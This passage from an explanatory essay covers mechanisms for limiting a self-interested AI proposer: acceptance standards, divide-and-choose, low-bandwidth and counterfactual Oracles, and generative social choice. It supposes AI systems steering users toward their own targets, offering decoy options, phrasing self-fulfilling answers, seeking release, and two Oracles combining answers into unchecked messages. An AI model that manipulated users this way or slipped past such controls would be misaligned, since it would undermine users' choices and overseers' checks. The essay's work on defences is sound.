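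This protection works even if she doesn't know what the AI is aiming for. She also doesn't have to promise to refuse anything, because refusing a 32-hour plan is now the better choice. But she has to work to keep an alternative usable, and the protection weakens as the alternative goes out of date. If a new exam means that she wants 30 hours next year, the old plan is 12 hours off, and she will accept anything up to 42.

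### A standard set in advance

A chooser with a poor fallback can still commit to refusing anything below a certain standard. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) works out how much this can achieve when an adviser searches on her behalf and shows her only one of the options he finds.

Suppose a woman asks a letting agent to inspect three flats and show her one. Each flat is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, and having no flat is worth 0. If she inspected all three herself and took the best, she would get 75 on average. The table shows what she gets from agents with different tastes.

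| Her standard | Agent shares her tastes | Agent's tastes are unrelated | Agent's tastes are the opposite | Chance that no flat qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 12.5% |
| 79 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 50% |
| 95 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 86% |

With a standard of 50, the principal loses little if the agent shares her tastes and gains a great deal if he doesn't. Higher standards make his tastes almost irrelevant, but they often leave her with nothing.

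Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can always set a standard that secures at least half of what she would get by searching herself, whatever the adviser wants. She can set it at the level that the best option has an even chance of reaching, which here is about 79. Half the time, at least one option reaches the standard, so she gets at least that much. On average, she also gets at least half of any value above the standard, because when an option exceeds it, there is at least an even chance that no other option qualifies and the adviser has to show her that one. Half the standard plus half of everything above it is at least half of what the best option is worth on average.

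In this example, a standard of 50 does better than 79, because the proof is designed for the worst case. In that case, nearly all options are worth 1, but each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an option worth 1,000, which the adviser happens to dislike. If she searched for herself, she would get about 2 on average. If her standard allows options worth 1, the adviser will always show her one of those, and she gets 1. If it rules them out, she gets 1,000 once in 1,000 searches, which is also 1 on average.

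The guarantee rises to about 63 per cent if the adviser's tastes are unrelated to hers and no single value is especially likely. It approaches 75 per cent in long searches if she can also see how much he likes each proposal, because she can then hold the ones he likes best to a higher standard.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a single proposal and a suitable acceptance rule can reproduce the result of any more elaborate procedure. In their model, the decision-maker therefore gains nothing by asking to see several options instead of one.

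The proof assumes that the options are independent of one another, that she knows how good they tend to be and how many the adviser will inspect, and that he prefers any accepted proposal to none. It also assumes that she sticks to her standard. She would rather take a flat worth 40 than have nothing, and if the agent expects her to give in, a standard of 50 is useless.

Above all, she must be able to tell what the proposal is worth to her. Suppose an agent with the opposite tastes can make any flat look worth 60. Every flat then passes her standard of 50, and her average falls back to 25. A standard doesn't protect someone who approves a plan too long to check or a medical treatment she can't evaluate.

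### Dividing and choosing

When two people share something, one can divide it into two parts and the other can choose a part. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that each can secure at least half by their own valuation. The divider does so by making two parts that she values equally, and the chooser by taking the part he prefers. The divider, who is the proposer here, has a reason to be fair because she gets the part the chooser leaves.

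The divider can do better if she knows the chooser's tastes. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. She cares only about chocolate, and he likes both equally. If she doesn't know this, she can cut across both halves and be sure of half the chocolate. If she knows, she can put nearly all the chocolate in one piece, and the vanilla with a sliver of chocolate in the other. He takes the second piece because it is slightly larger, which leaves her almost all the chocolate. He still gets his guaranteed half, but nearly all the gain from their different tastes goes to her. *Truthful Fair Division* (2010) describes this strategy and points out that the chooser can respond by misleading the divider about what he likes.

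A divider who relies on a guess about the chooser's tastes takes a risk. *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2012) considers a divider who guesses wrong. If the chooser turns out to prefer chocolate slightly, he takes the piece she had meant for herself and leaves her with the vanilla.

A proposer who divides the options loses her advantage when the two people's tastes are exactly opposed. In *Adversarial Selection* (2026), one side sorts candidates into groups and the other picks one from each. Suppose a manager and a rival rank six candidates in opposite orders and must select two. If the manager makes two groups of three, she does best by putting her top three together, and the rival then picks her third and sixth choices. If the rival makes the groups, she gets her first and fourth. Choosing is better than dividing here because neither person can gain unless the other loses.

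An AI that has worked with someone for months may know that person's tastes well. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) cites research on how dividers can exploit what they learn about the chooser over repeated divisions. It also cites research on newer procedures under which a cautious divider gains nothing from this knowledge.

The method applies to fewer AI drafts than its reputation suggests. It restrains the divider only because she keeps the part the chooser rejects. It could work for two AI agents dividing chores between their users. It doesn't restrain the AI that drafts the three email replies, because the AI isn't left with the ones the woman rejects.

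### Letting the AI choose from a human list

People can also write the options themselves and let the AI pick one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an *Oracle*, an AI that people confine to answering questions. As a worst case, they assume it is extremely intelligent and would give any answer that got it released. Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. In the most restricted version, it can answer only yes or no.

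In the teacher's case, she lists plans with 18, 20 and 22 hours of practical work, and the AI chooses among them. An AI with a target of 32 hours will pick 22, but she can do no worse than the worst plan on her list. The list will leave out any method she has never heard of, so reversing the roles suits decisions where the options are easy to list and hard to judge, such as which of ten research projects to fund.

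Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest testing whether the AI chooses well by funding both its choice and another project picked at random from the list. They would reward the AI for how much better its choice does. The comparison would also help people who want to know whether the AI's recommendations are worth following.

The answers on the list must be safe in combination as well as individually. Suppose people have checked 32 possible answers and want to ask a question with 1,024. They could ask two Oracles for half the answer each, but together the two can produce 1,024 combined messages that nobody has checked. An Oracle whose reward depends on a whole series of answers raises the same problem, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require a separate reward for each question, settled before the next question.

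A list also can't prevent an answer from making itself true. If an Oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and push up the price. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an Oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answers may choose wording that makes them come true. A fixed list removes that freedom, but the Oracle can still pick whichever listed answer is easiest to make true.

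Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual Oracle*, addresses this problem. Occasionally, a mechanism hides the Oracle's answer from everyone and scores it automatically, and the Oracle is rewarded only for these hidden answers. They tested it on invented companies whose profits rose when people read a high forecast. One company would earn 6 with no published forecast but 10.5 with a published forecast of 10.5, so an ordinary Oracle could be exactly right by exaggerating. The counterfactual Oracle learned to forecast 6. The company earned 7.8 when people read that forecast, so the forecast was less accurate, but the design removed the incentive for manipulation.

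### Statements that represent a crowd

A list that people write in advance leaves out whatever they didn't think of. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered no compromise between staying in the European Union and leaving it. The paper's method lets a language model write the options but limits how badly the resulting list can represent the people it is for.

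Participants first describe their views in their own words. The method then uses the model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and to write the statement that best satisfies a certain number of people within a group.

Suppose 100 people need five statements, each of which should represent 20 of them. The model searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The process adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who rated it highest, and repeats the search with the remaining 80. After five rounds, each person has been matched with one of the five statements.

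Fish and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *balanced justified representation*. If 20 of the 100 people would all rate some statement at least 4 out of 5, then at least one of them ends up with a statement they rate at least 4. In the first round that sets aside any of the 20, all of them are still available, so the model could have written the statement they like. The statement it chose must therefore be rated at least 4 by all 20 people set aside in that round, including anyone from this group.

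The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including those left off the list, so unlike a veto, it limits what a proposer can achieve by leaving something out. But it is met even if only one of the 20 gets a statement she rates at least 4, and it doesn't protect a group of 15.

It also assumes that the model performs both tasks perfectly. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, proves a weaker guarantee for a model that makes limited errors. The guaranteed ratings fall by twice the error in predicting ratings, plus the amount by which the written statements fall short of the best ones. If the prediction error were 0.25 and the shortfall 0.5, the 20 people who could have agreed on a 4 would be guaranteed only a 3. With other kinds of error, a group may need more than 20 people to have any claim.

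Large crowds are a further difficulty because the model has to take in everyone's views at once to write the best statement. Fish and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form, no process can avoid taking in all the views at once without an impractically large number of requests to the model. But if preferences follow simple enough patterns, the process can rely on random samples of participants.

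They tried the method on abortion policy, using the views of 100 people in the United States to produce five statements. They then assigned each statement to 20 people in a new sample of 100. Of the new sample, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is encouraging, particularly because the raters hadn't contributed to the statements. But high ratings can't show that no better statement existed, which is what the guarantee is about.

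The model in this process both writes the statements and predicts how people will rate them. If it underrates a view in both tasks, the process will leave that view out and still appear to satisfy its own guarantee. Asking real people to rate some of the statements, including some that the model didn't write, would help check for this.

### Applying the rules to AI drafts

Three simple habits follow from these ideas for someone who uses a drafting AI. She can state her criteria before she sees a draft, ask what the AI left out, and put the options in random order. The support for these habits comes from the models and from indirect evidence. None of the experiments on writing assistants or shopping agents tested them as protection for users.

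Before she asks for a plan, the teacher can write down that she wants 18 to 22 hours of practical work. If she keeps to this, an AI aiming for 32 hours can get no more than 22. She will also have a record of what she wanted before the drafts could influence her. But she seldom knows how many plans the AI considered or how good the possible plans are, so the theorem doesn't guarantee her half the value of searching for herself. Her criteria may also miss something, and a plan with 20 hours of practical work could still be worse than the one she would have written. A proof also can't establish whether people keep to their criteria once they see a polished draft.

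Asking an AI what it left out will probably help if the omission was an accident. An email assistant that suggested three acceptances can easily write a refusal on request. But the same AI also writes the list of omissions. If it favors a particular outcome, it could mention only poor alternatives, which would act as decoys and make its first draft look better. A specific request, such as one for the best plan with no more than 20 hours of practical work, makes this harder. Unlike the warnings that failed to help users of slanted writing assistants, asking what was left out might also bring up new options.

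Choosing the order of votes at random takes away the advantage of whoever would otherwise set it, though the result is still arbitrary. If the three housemates drew lots for which repair to hold back until the second vote, and voted sincerely, each repair would have a one-in-three chance of winning.

Shuffling the products in an online shop would likewise stop a site from selling the best place on the page, but an agent that favours the top row would still choose badly for its user. The assistant that took the first of three restaurant offers could pay $14 for a meal that the others sold for $11 and $9. It would pay $11.33 on average if it waited for all three offers and picked one at random, and $9 if it compared them.
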